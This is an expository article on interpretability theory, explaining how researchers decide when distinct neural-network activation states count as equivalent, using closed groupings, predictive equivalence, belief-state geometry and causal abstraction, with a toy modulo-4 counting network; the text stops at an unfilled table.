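# When different internal states of a neural network count as the same

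## What it means to treat different internal states as the same

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called its activations. An internal state is the list, or vector, of activations at one place, for instance one layer and one position in a text, while the network processes one input. In a large language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, this vector usually has thousands of entries.

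People who describe trained networks almost never list such vectors. They write that a model "tracks the subject of the sentence" or "represents fear", and each phrase covers an enormous number of vectors. Whether the phrase is legitimate depends on what those vectors have in common. Older fields have the same problem. Physicists assign one temperature to countless arrangements of molecules. Philosophers of mind ask how one kind of pain could occur in brains that differ in detail, which they call multiple realisation. Computer scientists merge two states of a machine when no sequence of inputs would lead to different outputs from them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, have inherited the question and several competing answers.

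### Why raw states almost never repeat

Language models practically never enter exactly the same state twice unless the text itself repeats, so we can't avoid grouping states by waiting for an exact repeat and seeing what the two occasions share. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Under mild assumptions about how developers initialise and train the model, any two different prompts lead, with probability one, to different states at the last token.

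Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Every component of a standard transformer is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. They then show that the result survives gradient descent, the usual training procedure, because a training step can distort the space of parameters but does not map a region of positive volume into the measure-zero set where the prompts' final states coincide.

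They also looked for collisions directly, by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web text and program code. In about five billion comparisons, they found no two identical states in any layer of any model they tested. The threshold for a collision was a distance of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token of the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

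The theorem is about real numbers, but actual parameters and activations are finite-precision values, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. A state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible values, which is fewer than the number of possible 4,000-token prompts from a vocabulary of 128,000. Some long prompts must therefore share a last-token state on real hardware, though anyone is unlikely to find such a pair by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even after rounding the weights to four bits. The collisions they describe are deliberate, such as those created by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same starting vector.

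They also recovered the exact text of all 100 prompts they tested from the stored states at every position of one layer in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. So the states that someone labels "fear" contain enough detail to reconstruct the particular wording that produced them, in addition to whatever they share. A rule that counts these states as the same has to ignore most of that detail. Requiring equal outputs instead of equal states does not help much if the equality has to be exact, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches an extension of the theorem from states to the model's output probabilities. A usable rule must make a coarser comparison or allow some tolerance.

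None of this shows that the network uses the differences, because two states can differ in a number that no later computation depends on.

### Equivalence classes and coarse-grainings

A rule for treating states as the same must meet three conditions to sort them into separate groups. Each state must count as the same as itself. If x is the same as y, then y must be the same as x. And if x is the same as y and y is the same as z, then x must be the same as z. A rule that meets these conditions is an equivalence relation, written x ~ y. All the states equivalent to x form its equivalence class. The classes form a partition of the set of states, which means that each state belongs to exactly one class.

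The last condition, transitivity, rules out counting two states as the same whenever they lie within a distance of 0.1 of each other, because a chain of such short steps can connect states that are arbitrarily far apart. Similarity alone therefore doesn't divide states into classes, so someone or something has to set the boundaries.

A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map Π from a set X of detailed states to a smaller set A of categories. Every coarse-graining brings an equivalence relation with it, as Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, spells out for physical devices:

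x ~ x′ exactly when Π(x) = Π(x′).

Measurements often coarse-grain internal states, giving the same result for different ones. *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics* (Atmanspacher and beim Graben, 2018) models the electroencephalogram as the sum of many neurons' activations. If one neuron's activation rises by a small amount and another's falls by the same amount, the sum doesn't change. The activation vectors before and after are then "epistemically equivalent" with respect to that measurement. Atmanspacher and beim Graben stress that whether brain states grouped this way have anything to do with mental states is a separate question.

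One grouping is finer than another if each of its classes fits inside a single class of the other. In the finest grouping every state has its own class, so no general statement is possible, while the coarsest puts all states in one class and so distinguishes none of them.

### Closed groupings

Many useful groupings lie between the extremes, but only some of them support predictions in their own terms. Write F(x, u) for the state that follows x when the next input is u. A grouping Π is closed if, for all states x and x′ and every input u,

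Π(x) = Π(x′) implies Π(F(x, u)) = Π(F(x′, u)).

The present class and the next input determine the next class, whichever member of the present class the system is in. So there is exactly one rule G on the classes such that Π(F(x, u)) = G(Π(x), u). Someone who knows the present class can discard the detailed state and use G to compute later classes from the inputs.

Dehghani proves the version without inputs. He uses "representative dependence" for the case where the condition fails, when two states in the same category now land in different categories at the next step. (He uses "closure" differently, for whether a system selects its own next operation.) The version with inputs goes back to the theory of finite machines. Curtis (1967), in *Generalized Decomposition Theory of Finite Sequential Machines*, a NASA technical note, defines a pair of partitions such that each input sends every block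 of the first into a single block of the second. When the two partitions are the same, the definition describes a closed grouping. Engineers wanted such partitions because they show how to build a large machine out of smaller ones. *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) credits the underlying algebra to Hartmanis and Stearns.

When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) generalise from this example in *Software in the natural world*, proposing that a natural system "runs software" to the extent that it has a coarse level whose events depend only on other events at the same level.

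In a language model, the step from x to F(x, u) can go from one token to the next. In that case x has to include the stored activations of earlier positions, because later positions use them. The step can also go from one layer to the next, and the question is then whether the class in an early layer determines the class in a later one.

### A network that counts to four

A toy network makes the definitions concrete. It receives a string of a's and b's, and after each symbol it outputs "yes" if the number of a's so far is a multiple of four (zero included) and "no" otherwise. Its internal state consists of three numbers:

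(cos(πk/2), sin(πk/2), m).

Here k is the remainder when the number of a's is divided by 4. The third number, m, is +1 if the last symbol was an a and −1 if it was a b. The first two coordinates behave like a clock hand with four positions: (1, 0) for k = 0, (0, 1) for k = 1, (−1, 0) for k = 2 and (0, −1) for k = 3. Each a moves the hand a quarter turn, and a b leaves it in place. The output is "yes" exactly when the first coordinate equals 1, so m affects neither the output nor any later state.

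Unlike a trained language model, this network has only eight states, and they recur constantly. Even so, eight states admit 4,140 different partitions.

Suppose an observer groups the states by their current output, with count 0 in one class and counts 1, 2 and 3 in the other. The output is "no" after both "a" and "aaa", so the two resulting states fall into the same class. After one more "a", the first string reaches count 2 and the output is still "no", but the second returns to count 0 and the output becomes "yes". The grouping is therefore not closed, because the same input sends two states in one class to different classes.

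Grouping by parity, {0, 2} and {1, 3}, does better in this respect. The grouping is closed because an a always moves the network from one class to the other and a b never does. But the even class contains count 0, where the output is "yes", and count 2, where it is "no". Knowing the parity is therefore enough to predict the parity after any further input, but not to determine the output.

The four counts meet both demands. Each of the four classes contains two states, which differ only in m.

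| Grouping | Number of classes | Closed? | Fixes the present answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states together | 1 | yes | no |
| Present answer | 2 | no | yes |
| Parity of the count | 2 | yes | no |
| Last symbol (m) | 2 | yes | no |
| Count modulo 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Every state alone | 8 | yes | yes |

Partition refinement is a mechanical procedure for getting from the answer to the counts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as a standard way to shrink a finite machine without changing its behaviour. It starts with states grouped by output, then keeps splitting any class whose members move to different classes on the same input. In the toy network, it starts with {0} and {1, 2, 3}. On input a, count 3 moves to 0 while counts 1 and 2 stay inside the larger class, so 3 splits off. Count 1 then moves to 2 while count 2 moves to 3, now in its own class, so 1 and 2 separate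 as well. After that, no input forces another split, so states that differ only in m stay together.

Grouping the states by distance would have given a different result. The two states with count 0, (1, 0, +1) and (1, 0, −1), are 2 apart, while (0, 1, +1), which has count 1, is about 1.41 from (1, 0, +1). A method that merged nearest neighbours would therefore join states with different counts before it joined states with the same count, because m affects the distance between states even though the network doesn't use it.

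Distance does matter once the numbers are noisy. Dehghani requires the regions that stand for different categories to lie more than twice the measurement uncertainty apart. For the four counts, this allows an uncertainty of up to about 0.7 in each state. He also relaxes closure for systems with random disturbances, requiring only that each region lead to the right successor with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Equivalence can also be a matter of degree. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses measures of how much two situations differ for the purposes of planning, where zero means exact equivalence and small values mean tolerable errors. However, "nearly equivalent" is not an equivalence relation, because a chain of small differences can add up to a large one, so anyone who wants classes must still decide where to draw the boundaries between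 them.

### Three questions about a grouping

Claims that a network "has" some category often run together three questions that the toy network keeps apart.

Whether the grouping is good for this network depends on what we require of it. Grouping states by their present answer is adequate for knowing the output now but useless for knowing it two symbols later. Requiring only that a grouping be closed is too weak, because putting all states in one group meets that requirement, and so does grouping by m, which plays no part in the output.

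Two groupings in the table pass both tests, the four counts and the eight single states. Others pass too, because the two values of m can be separated for only some of the counts. The four counts are the coarsest, meaning that every grouping that passes both tests is at least as fine. To see why, suppose a closed grouping that fixes the answer put two states with different counts in the same class. Feeding in just enough a's would bring one count to a multiple of four but not the other. Because the grouping is closed, the resulting states would still share a class, yet the output would be "yes" for one and "no" for the other, which contradicts the assumption that the grouping fixes the answer.

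This uniqueness holds only for a given prediction target. If the question were whether the number of a's is even, two classes would be enough. Shalizi and Moore argue similarly in *What Is a Macrostate?* that thermodynamic macrostates, such as a gas at a given temperature and pressure, form the unique maximal partition that satisfies two conditions. The partition must be consistent with our observations, which depends on us, and the system's present class must be enough to predict its next one, which depends on the dynamics. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) adds that different contexts may call for different predictive partitions of the same system.

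A system can have several closed groupings if we don't require the coarsest one. *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata* (2007) notes that they form a lattice, an ordering in which any two groupings have a closest common refinement and a closest common coarsening that are also closed. Parity and m, for example, combine into a closed grouping with four classes that are not the four counts. Rosas and colleagues find a lattice of self-contained levels in complex systems generally, and treat it as a blueprint of the system. Atmanspacher and beim Graben are more wary of multiple groupings. They argue that partitions of a chaotic system chosen ad hoc will usually be incompatible, meaning that no well-defined map leads from one to the other. If they are right, two researchers whose categories for the same network look equally sensible may be unable to translate between them.

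A grouping of one network's states can sometimes be matched to a grouping of another's, but even a good and unique grouping is not guaranteed a match. For example, a second network might receive high and low tones where the first receives a's and b's, and store its count in four separate units, one of which is active at a time. The two networks share no inputs or coordinates, but an observer can still pair their classes by the order in which they follow one another. Order alone leaves four possible pairings, one for each position at which the cycle could start, and comparing outputs narrows these to one. The grouping given by m may have no counterpart in the second network, even though it is perfectly closed, because the second network may keep no trace of the last symbol.

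### Five answers

All three questions depend on what justifies putting two states in the same class. Researchers have given five main answers. The first, called predictive equivalence, is that states belong together if they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. The second uses causal abstraction, the relation in which exchanging one state for another in the same class has the effect that a simpler causal model of the network predicts. The third bases the categories on the geometry of activation space, especially the directions that tools such as sparse autoencoders pick out. The fourth bases them on regularities in the world outside the network that any good learner would have to pick up. The fifth is that observers choose the categories, which can be more or less useful for a purpose, and that there is no fact independent of purposes about which categories are right.

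## States grouped by the future they lead to

The first answer, predictive equivalence, treats two states as the same if and only if they generate the same outputs for all possible future inputs. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen takes this definition from automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines.

The rule is appealing because it requires very few choices. For given inputs and outputs, one coarsest grouping loses no information about the system's behaviour, and finding it doesn't require picking a number of classes or a distance threshold. The rule also ignores how a system stores its states, so two networks that read the same symbols and give the same answers have the same classes, however different their activations are.

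### Continuations that separate states

For systems that answer yes or no, the exact form of the rule is the Myhill-Nerode relation, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out in the late 1950s. It compares input strings. Two strings x and y are equivalent if no continuation z, including the empty one, leads to different answers:

x ~ y exactly when, for every z, answer(xz) = answer(yz).

Two strings belong to different classes if one z distinguishes them, so proving that they belong to the same class requires an argument that covers every z.

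In the toy network described earlier, which answers "yes" when the number of a's is a multiple of four, three continuations separate all four counts:

| Count so far (modulo 4) | Nothing added | "a" added | "aa" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |

The empty continuation separates count 0 from the rest. Adding one to the count separates 3 from 1 and 2, because only 3 reaches a multiple of four, and adding two separates 2 from 1. No continuation separates two strings with the same count, since adding the same symbols to both leaves their counts equal. So there are exactly four classes, and the last symbol, which the network stores as m, doesn't affect which class a string is in. This derivation uses only strings and answers, and it gives the same result as partition refinement, which works on the states.

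Two strings are in the same class, relative to a set of strings, if appending the same ending to both always gives two strings in the set or two outside it. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite machine can recognise the set exactly when there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. Some simple sets, such as the strings of correctly balanced brackets, have infinitely many classes. Adding k closing brackets balances a string only if it has exactly k unclosed brackets, so each number of unclosed brackets needs its own class.

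The continuation that separates two states can also be very long. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh will produce a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two nearly empty boards allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills on one and not on the other. A test of only the next output therefore gives little evidence about whether a model has the right classes.

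### Versions with probabilities

Most systems of interest don't answer yes or no. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed, extends the relation to random sequences. Ay and Crutchfield (2004), in *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources*, give its central definition. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

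The causal states and their transitions form the unique smallest optimal predictor of the sequence. Ay and Crutchfield also apply the idea to the internal states of the system that generates the sequence. They merge two states if the system would produce the same random process starting from either one.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A source repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a fresh random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing "10", the observer is equally likely to be at either of two positions in the cycle. After either history, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But "00" follows "01" half of the time and never follows "10", so the two histories belong to different classes.

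Lumpability is the equivalent of a closed grouping for Markov chains, where the present state fixes the probabilities of the next one. A partition is lumpable if, for any classes A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B. If each input to the toy network is an a with probability p, grouping by parity is lumpable, because every state moves to the other parity with probability p. Grouping by the present answer is not lumpable, because count 3 in the "no" class moves to "yes" with probability p, while counts 1 and 2 cannot reach "yes" in one step.

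Bisimulation adds actions. Researchers use it in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same observation (which can include the reward) and if, for every action, they have the same total probability of moving into each class. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the map from states to classes and require

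P(y′ | f(x), a) = Σ P(x′ | x, a), summed over the states x′ in class y′.

They call this requirement deliberately strong. Someone who only wants to preserve the expected reward or the best course of action can often merge more states.

Bisimulation can also separate states that predictive equivalence merges. For example, suppose two machines each pause for one step and then show heads or tails with equal probability, but one tosses its coin before the pause and the other after it. Their starting states give the same probabilities for every future output, so they are predictively equivalent. They are not bisimilar, because only the first machine moves into a state where the result is already settled. When a neural network reads a given text, its state and the next input determine its next state, so the two rules give the same classes.

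### Extracting machines from trained networks

Around 1990, several groups trained recurrent networks on strings from simple artificial languages. These networks read one symbol at a time and carry a state vector from each step to the next. The groups then tried to recover a finite-state machine from the trained network. According to Kolen, they clustered the state vectors, treated each cluster as one state of the machine, and took the machine's transitions from the network's moves between clusters.

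Kolen objected that this replaces the definition of a state with closeness, and that states close together need not stay close. He ran a network with three recurrent units and no input, whose output is A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the cloud had stretched in one direction. By the seventh step it straddled the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth it had spread over the whole region the network visits. A cluster containing the thousand points would therefore lead to different outputs without any difference in input, and the extracted machine would appear random although the network is deterministic. Using smaller clusters would delay the split but not prevent it.

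In a closed grouping, each class determines the next when there is no input. If there are finitely many classes, the system must eventually return to one it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. If the classes also determine the outputs, the outputs repeat too. So a network that runs without input and whose outputs never settle into a cycle has no finite grouping of this kind, however the regions are drawn. Kolen's network shows that clustering can fail, but because it reads no input and has learned no language, it doesn't show how often clustering fails in practice. Kolen also objects that the choice of regions can change how complex the same system appears, which bears on the view that observers choose the categories.

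*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead of fixing the regions in advance. L* needs a teacher that can label any string and can either confirm a proposed machine or supply a string on which the machine is wrong. The algorithm fills in a table like the one above, with strings as rows and continuations as columns. Strings with identical rows count as one state until a new continuation separates them.

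The trained network serves as the teacher for L*. Running the network on a string gives its label, but confirming that a proposed machine matches the network would require checking infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate this step by comparing the proposed machine with a second one, built from regions of the network's state space, starting with a single region that covers everything. When the two machines disagree, Weiss and colleagues run the network on the strings involved. If the machine from L* was wrong, they give L* the string as a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, they split one to separate states that behaved differently. Every split, and every state of the resulting machine, is therefore justified by a specific input on which it makes a difference.

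The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained nine networks on random languages that need ten states. Most of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states (one had 155), and they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of length 1,000. An older method that cuts every dimension of the state space into equal intervals didn't finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

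Networks trained on balanced brackets were harder, as expected for a language with infinitely many classes. Each machine that L* produced was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one, up to a depth of eight. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though the network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had perfect accuracy on its training and test sets but accepted "25.net". For that network, the method reached 134 states before running out of time and did not find a machine that described the network well.

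The method still faces Kolen's problem. A chaotic network would force one split after another until the time limit, but this failure would be visible. Clustering, by contrast, returns a tidy machine even when the network doesn't implement one.

Training may also move states that predict the same future closer together. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, merged two states only if the network gave the same answer in both and the state vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. This recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages, one of which requires comparing counts modulo 3. Extraction became easier when they kept training a network that already made no errors, because the extra training compressed its state space.

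Transformers have no state vector that they carry from symbol to symbol, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the activations just before the output. They trained one-layer transformers on strings of length 32 to output the current state of a target machine, with three training runs per language. They recovered the target machine in all three runs for five of the seven languages, and in two runs for a sixth. The exception was Parity, which requires tracking whether the number of ones is odd. On strings of length 100, the Parity transformers made their first error after about 17 symbols on average, and their accuracy near the end was 46%. Parity has only two predictive classes, so a small number of classes does not guarantee that a transformer will learn them from examples.

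### Testing whether histories merge

Extraction finds whatever classes a network has, whereas Vafa and colleagues start from known classes and check whether a model's behavior matches them. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two histories that lead to different true states and finds the shortest continuations allowed after one but not the other. It does this for both the true machine and the model, then compares the two sets. In both tests, the model allows a continuation if it gives each token a probability above 1%.

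The main experiment uses taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the true state is the current intersection and the destination. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the current intersection from the last layer.

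| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same-state histories merged | Model's separating continuations that are correct | True separating continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The third column of results shows that the models often fail to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. A researcher who saw only the first two columns would probably conclude that all three models "know where the taxi is". The weakness has practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the chosen turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 74% of its routes validly when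 they replaced 75% of its turns.

Two features of the design make the scores look worse. The compression score for a pair of histories can only be 1 or 0, because histories that reach the same state have no true separating continuation, and a single disagreement is enough for a 0. A score of 0.10 therefore doesn't show how large the disagreements are. The benchmark also treats every legal turn as possible, but a model trained on shortest paths can reasonably give almost no probability to a legal but useless turn. When street lengths are altered, the route so far also gives some information about which streets are longer, so even an ideal predictor of that data might not merge all histories that reach the same state. These features account least for the failures of the random-walk model, which separates different states almost perfectly but still fails to merge half of the pairs that it should.

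Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. A transformer trained on championship games of Othello failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, while one trained on synthetic games did well. They also tested eight large language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, and the best compression score reported was 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But in any model, a probe may be able to read out a state that the model doesn't treat as one state, because the probe and the compression test measure different things.

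### Belief states

The taxi and board-game examples assume that a history determines the true state. Usually it only makes some states more likely than others. An ideal predictor then has to keep a belief state, a list of probabilities over the hidden states of the source, and update it after every symbol. Shai and colleagues write the update for a new symbol x as

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

Here η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. The entry of the matrix T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in hidden state i, emits x and moves to hidden state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

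For the source that repeats 0, 1, R, the belief starts at one third for each position. If the first symbol is a 1, it is the fixed 1 with probability two thirds and the random bit with probability one third. If a 0 follows, the two remaining positions become equally likely, as in the earlier example, and the next symbol reveals which one is correct. This source produces only seven different beliefs.

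With other sources, the observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on one called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state, and the set of all beliefs that can arise forms a fractal. They recorded the transformer's residual stream, the running vector at each text position to which every layer adds its output, and fitted a linear map from its 64 dimensions to the triangle. The mapped points formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and examined the other 80%. When they shuffled the pairing between inputs and beliefs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre, so the regression was not just reproducing the shape of its target data.

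A second source, RRXOR, emits two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 exactly when the two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer kept these states apart, even though it was trained only to predict the next symbol. Distances between its representations correlated strongly with distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). It kept them apart because a distinction that doesn't affect the next symbol can affect a later one, so a predictor that discards it will eventually make worse predictions.

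For RRXOR, however, no single layer contained the full set of beliefs, and Shai and colleagues found it only when they joined the activations of all layers. Grouping states by the last layer alone may therefore merge histories whose vectors are almost identical there but which the model as a whole still distinguishes. Adriaensen and Maene could rely on the last layer because their transformers had to name each state separately.

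Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs to make its predictions, so their evidence is correlational. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear layout, so good prediction does not require one. The linear layout that training produced is therefore an empirical finding about small networks, with sources of at most five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens.

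### When there are infinitely many classes

Mess3 has only three hidden states, but an observer can hold infinitely many different beliefs about which one it is in, and different beliefs imply different futures. Ay and Crutchfield note that researchers found this early in the study of hidden Markov models, which are sources like Mess3 whose hidden states an observer sees only through the symbols. Even calculating how random such a source is may require infinitely many effective states.

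The same thing happens with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose every bias is equally likely at first. The order of past tosses doesn't matter, so predictive equivalence merges heads-heads-tails with tails-heads-heads. But each toss adds a little evidence about the bias, so every combination of heads and tails counts gets its own class, and the number of classes has no limit. After one head and one tail, heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss, and the probability of two heads in a row is 0.300. After two of each, heads and tails are again equally likely on the next toss, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.286.

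Predictive equivalence therefore does not guarantee coarse categories. In a rich enough source, nearly every history can have its own class. The rule then groups histories hardly more than the raw states do, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the raw states are practically all different. Natural language is surely richer than a biased coin. A phrase like "represents fear" covers many histories that lead to at least slightly different predictions, so exact predictive equivalence cannot justify it.

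A defender of the rule can respond by tolerating small differences in prediction. One of Rosas's measures of how much two situations differ relaxes bisimulation in this way. The distance between two state-action pairs is the difference in their immediate rewards plus γ times the difference between the states that may follow, where γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The definition is recursive, because the same distance is used to compare the following states, and it has a unique solution. Rosas proves that the error in the estimated value of a state is at most the sum of the learning error and the abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, merging states can therefore add up to ten times the abstraction error to the estimate. Someone still has to supply the reward and decide how much error is acceptable.

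Researchers can also describe a state by its position in the space of beliefs instead of assigning it to a class, ignoring the directions in activation space that don't affect that position. The probability of any future is an average over hidden states, weighted by the belief, so two nearby beliefs always give similar probabilities for the whole future. Kolen's network shows that two nearby raw activations don't guarantee this.

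### Beliefs about several agents at once

Shai and colleagues note that for large sources, such as board games or natural language, the full space of beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could hold it only in compressed form. One way to compress it is to break the source into parts. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) study sources made up of several agents that react to one another's actions.

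They prove that beliefs about two such agents stay independent if they start out independent and the observer sees everything both agents do. A predictor can then keep a separate belief about each agent instead of a single belief over all combinations of their states. In one experiment, N agents pass messages around a ring, as in the game of telephone. A single belief over all combinations needs 9^N − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions compared with 40.

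The transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained on such data used the smaller form, a separate belief about each agent. With two interacting agents, a linear map recovered each belief almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). With three to five agents in the ring, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the residual stream was within one of the number predicted for separate beliefs. Beliefs about all combinations would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many dimensions.

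They also tested whether the network uses these beliefs, which Shai and colleagues had not done. They replaced the part of the residual stream that encodes the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence, and left the belief about the other agent alone. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal predictor would predict given the new belief. This kind of steering did not work for every source.

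Separate beliefs come closer to what people mean when they say a model tracks a particular speaker or character. Two histories can count as the same with respect to one agent but imply different things about another. But the separation depends on what the observer sees, and leaving out detail can make the states needed for prediction more complicated. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions from the data, the beliefs about the two agents became entangled, and an ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The transformers trained on the reduced data also used more dimensions, an average of 27 instead of 16.

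So far the results come from small transformers trained on artificial agents whose workings the experimenters knew. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint sequence can be described as the product of two agents in feedback, so the existence of such a description is not evidence that the source has two parts. A sequence may allow several such divisions, and it is not yet known which one a transformer will adopt.

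## States grouped by their causal role in a simpler model

When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the part of a transformer's state that encodes the belief about one agent, the predictions changed almost exactly as a new belief about that agent should change them. The second answer turns this kind of test into a rule for grouping states. It starts with a proposed causal model that is simpler than the network but describes what the network computes. Two states count as the same with respect to one variable of that model if the network still behaves as the model predicts when the relevant part of one state is replaced with that of the other.

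This rule works better than predictive equivalence for rich sources such as natural language, where nearly every history implies a slightly different future. Two states with different futures can still agree on one variable, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural, because other parts of the state account for the differences. The rule also leaves out information that a network stores but doesn't use, because an exchange changes the output only if later computation depends on what was exchanged. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a probe can recover such information because probing relies only on correlation.

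### Matching interventions

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and holds the variable at a chosen value, while the rest of the model runs as usual. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. The question is when a small causal model H, with a few meaningful variables, correctly describes the network, which is a large causal model L.

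Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, answer with two maps. The map τ turns a complete setting of the network's variables into a setting of the simpler model's variables, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. The two models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

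Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the simpler model. The condition for a closed grouping has the same form, with the next input in place of the intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that one condition of this form covers several definitions that researchers had stated separately. It also proposes a stricter version, in which each mechanism of the simpler model must individually match some part of the network, as well as whole runs agreeing.

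The condition alone allows τ to mix the activations in any way. Constructive abstraction also requires dividing the activations into blocks that don't overlap, one for each variable of the simpler model, plus one that the simpler model ignores. For each variable X, a function π_X maps the contents of its block to a value of X. Together these functions determine both τ and ω.

Each π_X coarse-grains its block, and the block contents that it maps to the same value form an equivalence class. An internal state therefore belongs to several classes, one for each variable. π_X may be undefined for contents that the network never produces, and these belong to no class.

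*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network wired by hand to compare pairs of inputs, each 0 or 1. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with 0. The two units hold (0, 0) if the inputs are equal, (1, 0) if x₁ is larger, and (0, 1) if x₂ is larger. The next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so exchanging (1, 0) for (0, 1) has no effect on anything later, and both states belong to the class "different".

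### Exchanging parts of the counting network's state

Researchers usually test an abstraction with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, replace part of the base state with the corresponding part of the source state, and continue the base run. The replacement always comes from an unmodified run on a real input.

The network that counts a's modulo 4 has the state (cos(πk/2), sin(πk/2), m). A simpler model of it has a single variable K, which starts at 0, increases by one modulo 4 with each a, and doesn't change with each b. The answer is "yes" exactly when K = 0. The first two coordinates of the network's state are the block for K, and m doesn't correspond to any variable in the simpler model.

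Suppose the base input is "a", which leads to (0, 1, +1), and the source input is "aab", which leads to (−1, 0, −1).

| Part taken from the source | State after the exchange | Answer after "a" | Answer after "aa" | Answer after "aaa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
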